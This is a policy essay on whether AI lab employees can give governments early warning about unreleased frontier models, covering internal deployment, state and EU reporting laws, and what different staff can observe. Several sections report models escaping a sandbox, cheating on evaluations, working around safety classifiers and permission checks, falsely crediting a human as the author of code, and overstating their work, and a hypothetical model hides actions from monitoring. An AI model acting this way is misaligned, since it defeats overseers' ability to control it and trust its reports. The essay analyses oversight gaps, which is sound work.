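# AI lab employees as a source of early warning about unreleased models

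## Unreleased models and the argument that staff see the danger first

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. New models spend weeks or months inside the company before customers can use them, and some never go on general sale. A model is unreleased until outside users get access to it. An unreleased model may already have a dangerous capability, which is an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as breaking into computer systems unaided or speeding up AI research beyond human supervision.

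To prepare for a dangerous capability, a government has to learn about it, and one possible source is the lab's employees. An insider report is information about a lab's models that a current or former employee gives to someone outside without the company directing them to. Whether such reports can give early warning depends first on who inside the lab knows what, which changes over a model's life.

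### From training run to release

A lab first pretrains a model on a huge collection of text and other data, then post-trains it to be an assistant that behaves as the company wants. The people who run the training know that the model exists, and sometimes the public does too. In November 2026, for example, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model until January (Gangwar, 2026, *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks*). But at this point nobody, including the company, knows what a model will be able to do.

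The first clues come from snapshots, which are copies of the model that engineers save and test during training. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model the company decided not to put on general sale, publicly describes in detail what happens next. A system card is a lab's report on a model's abilities and safety tests. Early signs in training suggested that Mythos Preview would have very strong general capabilities. The first staff to see such signs are mostly those who run evaluations, the structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. They also see more than later users will, because some tests use a "helpful-only" version, which has no safeguards against dangerous requests.

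Anthropic had let employees use snapshots of earlier models as soon as tests during training suggested they were ready. This time the company was worried enough to hold the model back for 24 hours. Only a small testing group could use it while staff from the alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen quick assessments. Among other things, they checked whether the model would try to steal its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and how it handled a week's worth of real prompts from Anthropic's coding agents. Research leadership reviewed their recommendation and lifted the block, and Anthropic began using the first early version internally on February 24, 2026. Until then, only a few teams and the leaders above them knew what the model could do.

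Internal deployment, the stage that began that day, makes a model available only to the company that developed it, for work such as writing code or doing AI research. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, gave the first full account of why it matters. They expected labs to do more of it because a very capable model may earn a lab more by automating the work of its AI researchers, its scarcest labour, than by serving customers, and because competitors cannot study a model that stays inside the lab. They acknowledged that their evidence for long internal use was limited, since companies publish so little about it. OpenAI had GPT-4 in house for six months before release. It finished Voice Engine, a voice generator, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024.

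The awkward word in their definition is "exclusively". Labs also do sensitive internal work with models that outsiders can use. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, therefore start from the task. For them an internally deployed model is one that performs "privileged tasks" inside the lab:

- AI research and development
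- machine learning engineering
- generating training data
- evaluating models
- alignment and safety research
- maintaining the core infrastructure for developing and deploying models

This is the better working definition for a government because it covers uses in which a model could sabotage or speed up the development of its successors, whether or not the model is also on sale. Insiders matter most when such a model is unreleased, because outsiders cannot test it.

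Access to a model at this stage varies. Stix and colleagues described three hypothetical arrangements: the whole company has access, perhaps along with contractors; only chosen teams do; or only a handful of leaders do, in the extreme case the chief executive alone. This makes a large difference to early warning, because a great many people may run into a dangerous capability by accident if everyone has access, whereas if only leaders do, there may be nobody who both knows about it and would want to tell a government. Stix and colleagues also raised the possibility that other AI systems are the model's only users, in which case an employee might never see the dangerous behaviour first-hand.

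Mythos Preview was at the open end of this range, and wide use revealed behaviours that the 24-hour review had missed. Anthropic wrote that the most concerning behaviours emerged only during monitored internal use, and it counted a few dozen significant incidents. In one behavioural test, a simulated user told an early version to break out of a sealed-off computer and get a message to the researcher in charge. The model gained broad internet access and emailed the researcher, who was not expecting it. Without being asked, it also posted details of its exploit on several obscure but public websites. Anthropic admitted that it had not been aware of this level of risk when it first deployed the early versions internally. This is one model at one company, but it fits what Stix and colleagues had expected, which is that labs discover some of what their models can do by using them.

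Gangwar reported that Anthropic will now wait 14 days before using a new model to improve future ones. The delay gives the company's testers more time to examine the model before the most consequential internal use begins.

The full safety review of Mythos Preview ran alongside internal use. Under Anthropic's procedure, specialists write up the evaluations, colleagues comment, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer makes the final judgement. At this stage, Anthropic also gave people outside the company access to the model on a significant scale for the first time. These outside testers, including government organisations, examined it for risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control. Some officials therefore learned about the model's abilities before the public did, through access that Anthropic had chosen to give them.

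Testing had shown by then that Mythos Preview could, without human help, find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that the software's makers didn't know about. Mainly for this reason, Anthropic offered it only to partners that maintain important software infrastructure, and only for cybersecurity work. Anthropic published the system card on April 7, six weeks after internal use began. Anyone could then read what the company believed the model could do, but only the partners and testers could check those claims.

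Even a general release can hide some of a model's capabilities from the public. Anthropic later released one new model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 is for general use and has safeguards that block tasks in high-risk areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Claude Mythos 5 has the relevant safeguards lifted and is available only to a small number of trusted partners. Fable 5 customers use the same underlying model but cannot see what it can do in the areas that worry governments most. Other models may never be released. Stix and colleagues pointed to Safe Superintelligence, a company that plans to make one product, a safe superintelligence, and will very likely keep every model it trains along the way to itself.

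### The "Right to Warn" letter

The case for relying on staff entered public debate on June 4, 2024 with *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter by Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo and eleven other current and former lab employees. Eleven of the thirteen came from OpenAI, and the other two, Ramana Kumar and Neel Nanda, came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, and Nanda was the only one of the five current employees to give his name. The prominent AI researchers Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter.

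The signatories wrote that AI companies hold substantial non-public information about what their systems can and cannot do, how well their protective measures work, and how likely different kinds of harm are. Companies had only weak obligations to share some of this with governments, and the signatories did not trust all of them to share it voluntarily. They argued that without effective government oversight of the companies, current and former employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable to the public". But confidentiality agreements kept those employees quiet, and ordinary whistleblower laws helped little because they focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks in question involved nothing illegal.

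They made four requests of the companies. A company should not use agreements to forbid criticism about risk, or withhold vested pay to punish it. It should set up an anonymous channel through which staff can reach the board, regulators and an independent expert body. It should let staff raise concerns about risk openly, as long as they protect trade secrets. It should not retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed. The signatories accepted that, once a proper anonymous channel exists, employees should try it first.

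The letter is famous, but it offers limited evidence that staff can warn a government. The signatories did not name any model or capability. They described what employees were in a position to know and what stopped them from speaking, but did not say how often an employee would spot a danger that officials had missed.

Official advisers took up the argument in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Gavin Newsom had requested. The report observed that most information about developers' practices comes from what the developers chose or had to disclose. It treated disclosure by employees as the exception, cited the letter, and recommended clear whistleblower protections.

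By 2026 many more staff were willing to sign a public statement. In July, 1,171 employees of frontier labs asked the US government, in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), to support an international effort to build the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. According to Stan (2026), in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, the signatories included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed by name. The statement shows that concern is widespread and that senior people will voice it. It is little evidence of whether they would make an insider report, because it concerns a trend that lab leaders already discuss in public, and signing it did not require revealing secrets about any unreleased model.

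### The argument in six premises

Neither group of signatories set out the whole chain of reasoning that a government would have to accept before it counted on staff. Written out, it has six premises:

1. A dangerous capability appears inside a lab before it appears anywhere outside.
2. Outsiders get no signal of it by other means.
3. At least one employee observes it.
4. That employee recognises it as dangerous.
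5. The employee tells a government official.
6. The official can act in time.

Each of these can fail while the others hold, and the following sections test them. If outsiders get a signal by other means, the failure does no harm, because the government has a second source. But if an employee sees the capability and misjudges it, or judges it correctly and keeps quiet, the government learns nothing and may be reassured by the silence.

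Modest doubts about each step also add up. Suppose observing, recognising, telling and acting in time each have an 80 percent chance of happening, given that the earlier steps have happened. The whole sequence then succeeds about 41 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), so a government could be fairly confident of every step and still miss more than half the cases. The 80 percent is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the real figures.

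A model's capabilities appear inside the lab first almost by definition, because the model itself exists there first. It is less certain that anyone there will notice them. Elicitation, the work of getting a model to show its full ability in a test, can fall short and make the model look weaker than it is. Anthropic reported that it had found oversights late in its evaluation of Mythos Preview that had put it at risk of underestimating the model. Bommasani and colleagues argued more generally that developers alone cannot fully understand this technology, and that outside evaluators are more numerous and varied than any internal team can be. Outsiders may therefore be the first to discover some dangerous capabilities, and only after release.

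The claim that outsiders get no signal except from employees was stronger in 2024 than it is now. Government testers saw Mythos Preview before the public did, and some laws now require labs to report on internal use. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access like an employee's. But the company still controls much of the other information outsiders receive. Anthropic's model cards and risk reports run to hundreds of pages, but Amodei conceded in an earlier essay that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*).

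The longer a lab keeps a model internal, the more advance warning an employee could give. An employee who told an official about GPT-4 when OpenAI first had it would have been six months ahead of the public. For Mythos Preview, a report on the first day of internal use would have come six weeks before the system card, and government testers may already have had the model for part of that time.

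## What official routes tell a government, and what they miss

Anthropic's staff used Claude Mythos Preview for 42 days, from February 24 to April 7, 2026, before the company announced it. OpenAI kept some earlier models back for longer. In *How useful is the information you get*, a post on the blog of the AI safety group Redwood Research, Buck put the time between the end of GPT-4's pretraining and its release at about seven months. He counted ten months for o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, because a version known as Q* existed by November 2023 and o1 came out in September 2024.

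Other models have no such interval to count. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by a model it had not released, as Retraction Watch (2026) reported in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*. That date shows when outsiders saw what the model could do, but not how long OpenAI had known. One of the OpenAI models that broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July was a research prototype that the company said it had never meant to release.

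Buck also asked how far into the future a crystal ball would have to see before he valued it as much as a frontier lab employee's access to private information, counting only what would help him make AI go well. His personal guess was 2.5 months. The lab staff he asked had a similar median view, but he wanted someone to run a proper survey.

The 2.5 months covers everything an insider learns, not just how far internal models are ahead of public ones. Buck thought the most important part was how labs train models to be safe. He thought insiders had only a small advantage on capabilities, because competition pushes labs to release models soon after testing them. He is also unusually well placed for an outsider because he talks to lab researchers all the time and hears the rumours, so an official without those contacts would be further behind.

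The long delays matter more to a government than the typical one because they could come when officials most need information. Buck expected the insiders' advantage to shrink in the near term, but thought it could grow a lot if one lab's AI systems sped up its research so much that it could stay ahead without releasing its best model.

### California's summaries and incident reports

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) has been in force since January 2026. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", which are companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These companies must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their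 models. The statute, in the unofficial copy in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), does not tie this duty to a release, so it also covers models the lab never releases.

What counts as a catastrophic risk is narrower than it sounds. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve one of the following:

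- expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft that the model carries out without meaningful human oversight
- a model evading the control of its developer or user

A model that greatly speeds up AI research does not meet this definition by itself, and neither does one that solves famous problems in mathematics. A lab could have either without being required to tell California.

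The summaries are also slow, due every three months or on "another reasonable schedule" that the lab chooses and communicates to the office in writing. If internal use is equally likely to begin on any day of a three-month cycle, the state waits about 45 days on average for the next summary, slightly longer than the time between the first internal use of Mythos Preview and its announcement. In the worst case, Anthropic would have sent a summary on February 23, the day before internal use began, and the next would have been due on May 23, more than six weeks after the system card became public.

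A prompt summary might not have alarmed its reader either, because a lab can summarize its risk assessment accurately and still leave out the fact a government most needs. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own rules for catastrophic risk, Anthropic concluded that such risks from Mythos Preview remained low, although the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems. The risks it weighed were known and novel chemical and biological weapons, misaligned models and automated research; it covered cyber capabilities in a separate part of the card. Anthropic's summaries to California are confidential and may have said more, since the company also tests its models under a separate compliance framework.

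Few officials will read the summaries of internal use, because California's Office of Emergency Services must restrict access to staff with a specific need to know. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law. The statute expressly lets the state forward incident reports and employees' reports to the federal government, but that clause does not mention the summaries, so federal officials may never see them.

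SB 53's second route is the incident report, which every frontier developer owes, whatever its revenue. The statute defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events:

1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
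4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.

Only the fourth kind of incident can occur before anyone is harmed, and it concerns what a model has done, so testers who find that a model could shut down a power grid have no incident to report. Legislators narrowed the scope late in the bill's passage. A California Assembly analysis noted that the amendments reduced some categories of incident "to those that actually result in harm".

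Two events in 2026 show how much California's law does not require AI labs to report. When an early version of Mythos Preview broke out of a sealed-off computer, a simulated user had told it to try, so the exception for evaluations probably applied, and nobody was hurt. The Hugging Face breach had a real victim, but the state said it did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, 2026). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). In November the state published recommendations that include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) also wrote in *Trust but Verify* that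 California would need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

When an event qualifies, the lab must tell the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the lab must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Both deadlines run from discovery, so they may never take effect at a lab with poor monitoring. The first public account of these reports, with names removed and figures combined, is due on January 1, 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*.

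SB 53 also requires a lab to publish a transparency report, but only when it makes a new model available for outsiders to use. Giving the model to someone whose main purpose is to evaluate it does not count. This exemption is sensible because labs would otherwise have a reason to keep testers out.

### New York and the European Union

Labs owe no reports yet under New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE), which takes effect on January 1, 2027 (The Paypers, 2026, *New York RAISE Act*). *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) compared RAISE with SB 53 and described their provisions on internal use as nearly identical. Large developers will owe New York the same confidential quarterly summaries that SB 53 requires. A similar law in Illinois takes effect on the same day as RAISE.

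New York's RAISE Act is mostly stronger than California's SB 53 where the two differ. Labs must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California, or within 24 hours in either state when lives are at imminent risk. New York also requires large developers to register with its Department of Financial Services before they develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state, and to renew the registration every two years. This gives officials a list of companies, but not of the models those companies use internally. But RAISE has no equivalent of SB 53's whistleblower clauses, and it covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in New York. A lab that trained a model elsewhere and let only its Californian staff use it might not have to tell New York anything about it.

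The EU AI Act can apply to internal models, but only indirectly. Its duties for general-purpose models apply when a company places a model on the market, and internal use would not normally count. But the Act also covers AI systems that a company puts into service "for own use", and one of its recitals treats a model as placed on the market once its provider has built it into a system and put that system into service. Labs usually connect an internal model to tools, code and computing infrastructure, which makes it part of a system. Kwon and Casper concluded that most models in operational internal use would come under the Act for this reason. The Act exempts systems that exist solely for scientific research and development, but Kwon and Casper argued that speeding up commercial model development should not qualify for the exemption.

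They also warned that the key boundaries were untested. The argument depends on the lab using the system in the EU, so a company that uses a model only in its American offices has a good case that the Act does not apply.

If the Act does apply, officials may still learn little. The code of practice sets out how companies that sign it will meet their duties for general-purpose models. It calls for detailed Model Reports, with evaluation results, when a company places a model on the market. For a purely internal model, Kwon and Casper expected regulators to receive mainly the company's Safety and Security Framework, a "high-level description" of its processes. This is hard to reconcile with their reading of the recital, because if building a model into an internal system counts as placing it on the market, the company should owe the detailed report too. Until the EU settles the point, labs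 have good reason to favor the interpretation that does not require the detailed report.

Officials could hear about a model earlier through Article 52 of the Act, which requires a provider to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the computing threshold for "systemic risk", or of the provider learning that it will. But this duty depends on the same definitions, and officials would learn only that a large model exists, not what it can do.

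The code's incident reporting is broader than California's. It covers a model's whole life and includes serious cybersecurity breaches, even if the company never releases the model. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face could qualify under that wording, provided the Act covered the model.

### Access before release

No US federal law requires labs to report on internal models. Executive Order 14409 of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order covers models that a classified benchmarking process identifies as having advanced cyber capabilities, and it has no provision for reporting incidents.

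The 30-day period runs up to a planned release, and the lab decides whether and when to plan one. If the framework had existed when Anthropic was preparing to offer Mythos Preview to partners on April 7, federal officials could have had access to the model from March 8, 12 days after Anthropic's staff began using it and 30 days before the public heard of it. That would have been a good result. But officials would have had no access to OpenAI's research prototype, because OpenAI never planned to release it.

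The arrangement has been less voluntary than the order suggests. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, 2026) described how the Commerce Department used export controls on June 12 to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1. OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Officials can therefore put heavy pressure on a lab over a model they know about, but this does little to help them discover models they don't know about, since both cases concerned models that the labs had released or were about to release. *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, 2026) reported that the administration was withholding details as late as November, so outsiders cannot check how much access the government gets.

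Testing by government institutes gives officials their own measurements, which no summary can provide. The main institutes are the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute. In May 2026 the UK institute reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete both of the institute's hardest publicly disclosed challenges in offensive cybersecurity. The institute keeps the contents private, so a lab could not have trained its model on the answers.

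A government can test an unreleased model only if the lab hands it over. The US AI Safety Institute's first agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic, announced in August 2024, provided for access to major new models before and after public release, which assumes that the models will be released. Government organisations did test Mythos Preview before its announcement, but Anthropic did not publish the dates, so outsiders cannot tell how far ahead of the public they were.

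Testers may also get a better-behaved model than the one staff have been using. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* highlights Anthropic's statement that nearly all the severe incidents involved earlier internal versions and that the final model was "greatly improved". An institute that received only the final version would have had little chance of seeing the behaviour that worried Anthropic most.

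### Three gaps in the rules

Kwon and Casper traced the weaknesses of these laws to an assumption shared with ordinary product regulation, that a company develops a product and then sells it, and that the danger comes from customers using it. They identified three gaps that follow when a lab uses a model internally. Their January 2026 paper covered SB 53, RAISE, the EU rules and a US Senate bill, and it predates the June executive order. Because the paper analyzes legal texts, it can show where a lab could withhold information from officials but not how often labs do.

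Kwon and Casper argue that it may be unclear whether internal use triggers any duty. Their main example from the state laws is the word "extensively". A lab's published safety framework must describe how it reviews risk assessments when deciding to release a model "or use it extensively internally", and neither state defines how much use that is. The objection is fair, but it matters less for early warning than they suggest. California's duty to send summaries is in a different clause, which refers simply to internal use, so a lab cannot avoid it by arguing that only 50 engineers have access.

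The revenue threshold leaves a more serious gap. A company with no product, such as Safe Superintelligence, is unlikely to have $500 million in revenue, however capable its models become. Below that threshold, it would owe California incident reports but no summaries of internal use. The companies most committed to keeping their models internal may therefore have the lightest duties. The federal framework plainly excludes models without a planned release.

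Laws require checks on a model at set moments, but an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system that a lab assesses in January and then adjusts throughout February with further training, new tools and new tasks. By March it may be far more capable, although no single change was large enough to require disclosure under the lab's own criteria. The EU code handles this better than the state laws because it calls for reassessment when certain things change, such as a model's access to tools or the computing power it uses to answer. But the lab still judges whether a change is material.

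Mythos Preview is evidence of this gap. Anthropic's 24-hour review took place before the most worrying behaviour appeared. The Institute for Security and Technology noted that the tasks that concerned the company, long-running ones on networked computers, had been hard to test in advance. A government tester with a fixed period before release has the same difficulty. More time helps, but some behaviour may appear only after months of ordinary work.

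Once a model is on sale, customers, researchers and competitors study it, and officials can learn from them. Officials don't have these sources for a model used only inside a lab. Kwon and Casper wrote that officials need information to establish that a model is subject to their rules, but can demand that information only after establishing this. The clearest case is the Senate bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would first have to know which company to ask. Its ban on releasing a model without complying would not affect a lab that released nothing.

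Officials know that the best-known labs, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, train frontier models, but they lack a way to find out which internal models a lab has and to check its account of them. SB 53 and RAISE require summaries, not the underlying test results, and neither law provides for independent verification of what the lab writes. California prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which should deter lies. But it exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith, so a lab that makes a reasonable, good-faith mistake in its assessment doesn't violate the prohibition.

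This is the strongest of the three objections, because clearer definitions and more frequent reports would not resolve it. Government testing resolves it only for models labs choose to share. For the rest, Kwon and Casper considered whistleblower protection essential, since people inside "may be the only reliable source of information about violations".

### Eight months in the life of an invented model

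An example with dates shows the combined effect of these routes. Suppose it is 2027, so RAISE is in force, and a large lab in San Francisco has an internal model called Heron. Staff in its San Francisco and New York offices use Heron, but nobody in Europe does.

- **January 11:** Training produces the first version worth testing.
- **February 1:** The lab starts using Heron to write code and run experiments.
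- **March 1:** Testers find that Heron can break into well-defended company networks without human help.
- **July 12:** An engineer discovers that Heron has been hiding some of its actions from the lab's monitoring software during ordinary work.
- **September 11:** The lab shuts Heron down without ever having released it.

In this example, the lab obeys the law, sends its summaries on the last day of each quarter, and updates its risk assessment within a month of the March discovery.

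| Route | First day an official hears anything | What the official learns |
|---|---|---|
| New York registration | Before January 11 | The lab develops frontier models; nothing about Heron |
| California and New York summaries | March 31 | The lab's own summary of the risk from internal use |
| New York incident report | July 15 | A brief account of the concealment, if it qualifies as an incident |
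| California incident report | July 27 | The same |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably never | Nothing, because the lab neither uses nor sells Heron in the EU |
| US voluntary framework | Never | Nothing, because the lab plans no release |
| US or UK institute testing | Never, unless the lab offers access | Whatever the institute measures |

The news would reach the government on March 31 only if the lab promptly revised its assessment and mentioned the new skill in the summary. That date is 58 days after internal use began and 30 days after the testers' discovery. If the revision took until April, the news would arrive on June 30, 121 days after the discovery. The July reports depend on the lab accepting that the concealment materially increased catastrophic risk, which its lawyers might well dispute.

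Even if the lab had planned to offer Heron to customers on September 11, federal officials could have had access to it no earlier than August 12, more than five months after the testers knew.

One of those testers could have told an official on March 1. If that day's discovery had been that Heron could do the work of the lab's best AI researchers, no route in the table would have clearly required the lab to report it.

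## Which employees can see a dangerous capability, and how well they judge it

The tester in the Heron example had one of the few jobs that would have let someone make the discovery on March 1. Nathan Labenz helped test GPT-4 for OpenAI before its release. In *The AI Whistleblower Initiative*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he guessed that "just hundreds or maybe low thousands of people globally" would be in a position to spot and raise critical concerns over the next few years, and that only a few dozen of them would ever think seriously about sounding an alarm.

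### What each job lets a person see

Training researchers know why a new model is better than the last one. Their knowledge mattered for Mythos Preview because Anthropic's index of its models' overall ability had begun to climb 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the company placed the break in the trend. If AI systems had caused the speedup by doing the research themselves, that would have been a dangerous capability. Anthropic interviewed the people behind the advances, who confirmed that the models of the time had not helped significantly. The company gave outside reviewers more detail but considered it too sensitive to publish, so very few people can check the explanation.

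The same researchers are also likely to notice training mistakes first. While Anthropic was training Mythos 5, technical errors caused the training process to grade the model's written reasoning in a small fraction of episodes. A model that learns to write acceptable-looking reasoning is harder to monitor, and users would have no way of knowing that this had happened.

Evaluators and red teams (people who deliberately try to draw dangerous behaviour out of a model) have the best evidence of what a model did in a test, because they can read the transcripts as well as the scores. Mythos Preview cheated in two ways Anthropic had not seen before in these tests. When asked to speed up a language model's training, it moved the computation into a function that ran outside the timed section. In a forecasting test, it found the data the grader would use to mark its answers and trained on that data.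 Anyone who had seen only the raw scores would have mistaken the cheating for skill. Anthropic excluded the affected runs.

Evaluators often have deep knowledge of only one danger. *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (TNW, 2026) cites a Financial Times report that OpenAI had shut its preparedness team at the end of July and given areas such as biology and cybersecurity to senior staff in existing teams. OpenAI denied disbanding the team and said that separate research leaders for cybersecurity, for biological and chemical capabilities, and for AI self-improvement all reported to its head of safety, Saachi Jain. On either account, the people who know most about one danger may know little about the others.

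Security and monitoring staff see rare events that almost nobody else would. Anthropic's monitoring of internal use caught Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers and broken permission checks, sometimes by overstating what the user had authorised. Anthropic put such cases at fewer than 0.01 percent of monitored completions (single model outputs). An engineer who read 100 completions a day would meet one less than once in 100 working days, on average. According to IT Brief UK, a limited internal rollout of an OpenAI model built to work for long periods revealed behaviour that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI halted access while it investigated. Staff watching that rollout knew about the problem before anyone who relied on the test results.

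At a lab that gives its staff wide access, the largest group of witnesses is probably the engineers who use a model every day and see how it behaves on real work. In an episode Anthropic published in June 2026, an employee asked Mythos 5 to get some code approved, and the model found that code written by an AI agent needed two human approvals. It had earlier saved a note to list the human as the author, which would have reduced the requirement to one approval, and it tried to do this until a permission check stopped it. The employee could see everything that happened in that session, but could not tell from it whether the model regularly behaved this way.

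Policy staff mostly learn about a capability second-hand, but they help write what the company tells governments, so they can compare it with the internal assessment. If a lab left the March discovery out of its summary to California, the person who drafted the summary would know at once, while Heron's testers might never find out.

Executives have the widest view, but they too depend heavily on other people's accounts. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer talked to employees and observed how research was going before judging that Mythos Preview was not close to replacing the company's researchers. Executives are also unlikely to make insider reports, because they usually give governments the company's position.

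### Compartments inside the lab

While developing o1 in 2024 under the codename Strawberry, OpenAI used a need-to-know restriction, which limits knowledge of a project to the staff who work on it. Only employees with clearance for the project could discuss it in shared parts of the office, according to Maginative's *Inside OpenAI's Security Lockdown*. "You either had everything or nothing," one person familiar with the rules told the Financial Times. *OpenAI tightens internal security amid fears of IP theft* (SiliconANGLE, 2025) dates the newspaper's report to July 2025 and adds that OpenAI had also begun to vet staff more closely. OpenAI sped up its security changes after January 2025, when the Chinese company DeepSeek released a rival model that it had allegedly trained on ChatGPT's output. Both articles relay the Financial Times's reporting, which relied on unnamed sources, so they count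 as one source. OpenAI has since refined the rules but still uses need-to-know restrictions.

Such rules are useful because they make it harder to steal a lab's secrets, which governments want too. But a government that presses labs to tighten security also reduces the number of people who could warn it, and this loss may be greatest for the most sensitive models. Staff without clearance also can't confirm a colleague's report.

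Labs differ in how much they let employees see. When Anthropic published a report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, it removed some passages from the public version but let its technical employees read them. Anthropic also said it would ask internal and external reviewers whether each redaction was appropriate. At a lab that does this, many people can notice if the public version omits something important.

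Charnock and colleagues proposed that labs disclose roughly how many employees have access to each internal model, how senior they are and whether access comes in tiers. A lab could give a regulator this information without revealing anything about how it built the model, and the regulator would then know whether 12 people or 1,200 might have seen a problem.

### Abilities that stay hidden from users and testers

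A person with access to a model won't necessarily see what it can do. In September 2026, Anthropic wrote that getting the most out of a model in biology remains "a challenging and error-prone process, even for expert researchers". Most employees use a model for tasks such as fixing bugs, not to find its limits, and they may see it fix bugs well without any sign that it could also take down a network.

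Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8 show how easily an ability can go unnoticed. When asked to speed up the training of a small language model, Opus 4.8 achieved an average speed-up of 33 times over roughly 30 trials, well short of the 51 times for its predecessor, Opus 4.7. The transcripts showed that Opus 4.8 fell short because it typically made one round of improvements after its first attempt, treated the result as good enough and stopped. Its best attempts came close to its predecessor's best. An employee who had tried it once or twice would probably have concluded that it was the weaker model.

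Testers can also misjudge a model because of a flaw in the test setup. Anthropic discovered that earlier runs of this test had used whatever type of processor the virtual machine was assigned. When it used the same processor type for every run, the score for Opus 4.7 rose from 35 to 51. A tester who had reported the original score to a government in good faith would have made the model look much weaker than it was.

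Outside specialists face the same limits. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, ran Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. It could not establish an upper bound on what the model could do, and said it would need harder tasks to find one. Results are even harder to interpret when a model suspects it is being tested. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (2026) found that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96 percent of cases.

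### When models do the research

Staff are also seeing less of the work itself. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from under 1 percent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so the exact figure is uncertain, but rating error is unlikely to explain such a large change in six months.

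An employee who supervises an AI model doing research often relies on the model's own accounts of its work, and these are unreliable. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 often stated guesses as facts when it could easily have checked them, exaggerated how complete its work was and failed to verify important claims. Mythos 5 once told an employee that a flaw in a new password storage system could let one customer's requests use another customer's login details. When the employee asked for proof, the model admitted that it had opened a test session but done nothing in it.

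Errors like this can mislead an insider. A model may confidently state that everything works when there is a real problem, or it may describe a problem it never observed. If the employee had trusted Mythos 5 and told an official about the flaw, the official would have received a sincere report of a test that never happened.

### Developers' estimates of their own speed-up

Insiders are often unsure of their own judgement. Labenz said about half the respondents to a survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative, a Berlin nonprofit that supports concerned insiders, lacked confidence they could tell whether something they had observed was a serious cause for concern. For this reason, the nonprofit's Third Opinion service lets insiders anonymously ask independent experts questions.

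Nobody has run an experiment on how well lab employees recognise dangerous capabilities. The closest evidence concerns a narrower question, whether skilled people know how much AI helps them. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) tested this for METR in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*. They recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their large, mature software projects for an average of five years. Every programmer listed real tasks from their project and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. The researchers then randomly decided, for each task, whether the programmer could use AI. When AI was allowed, most programmers used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

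The programmers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. Becker and colleagues defined the effect of AI as

S = (average time with AI ÷ average time without AI) − 1

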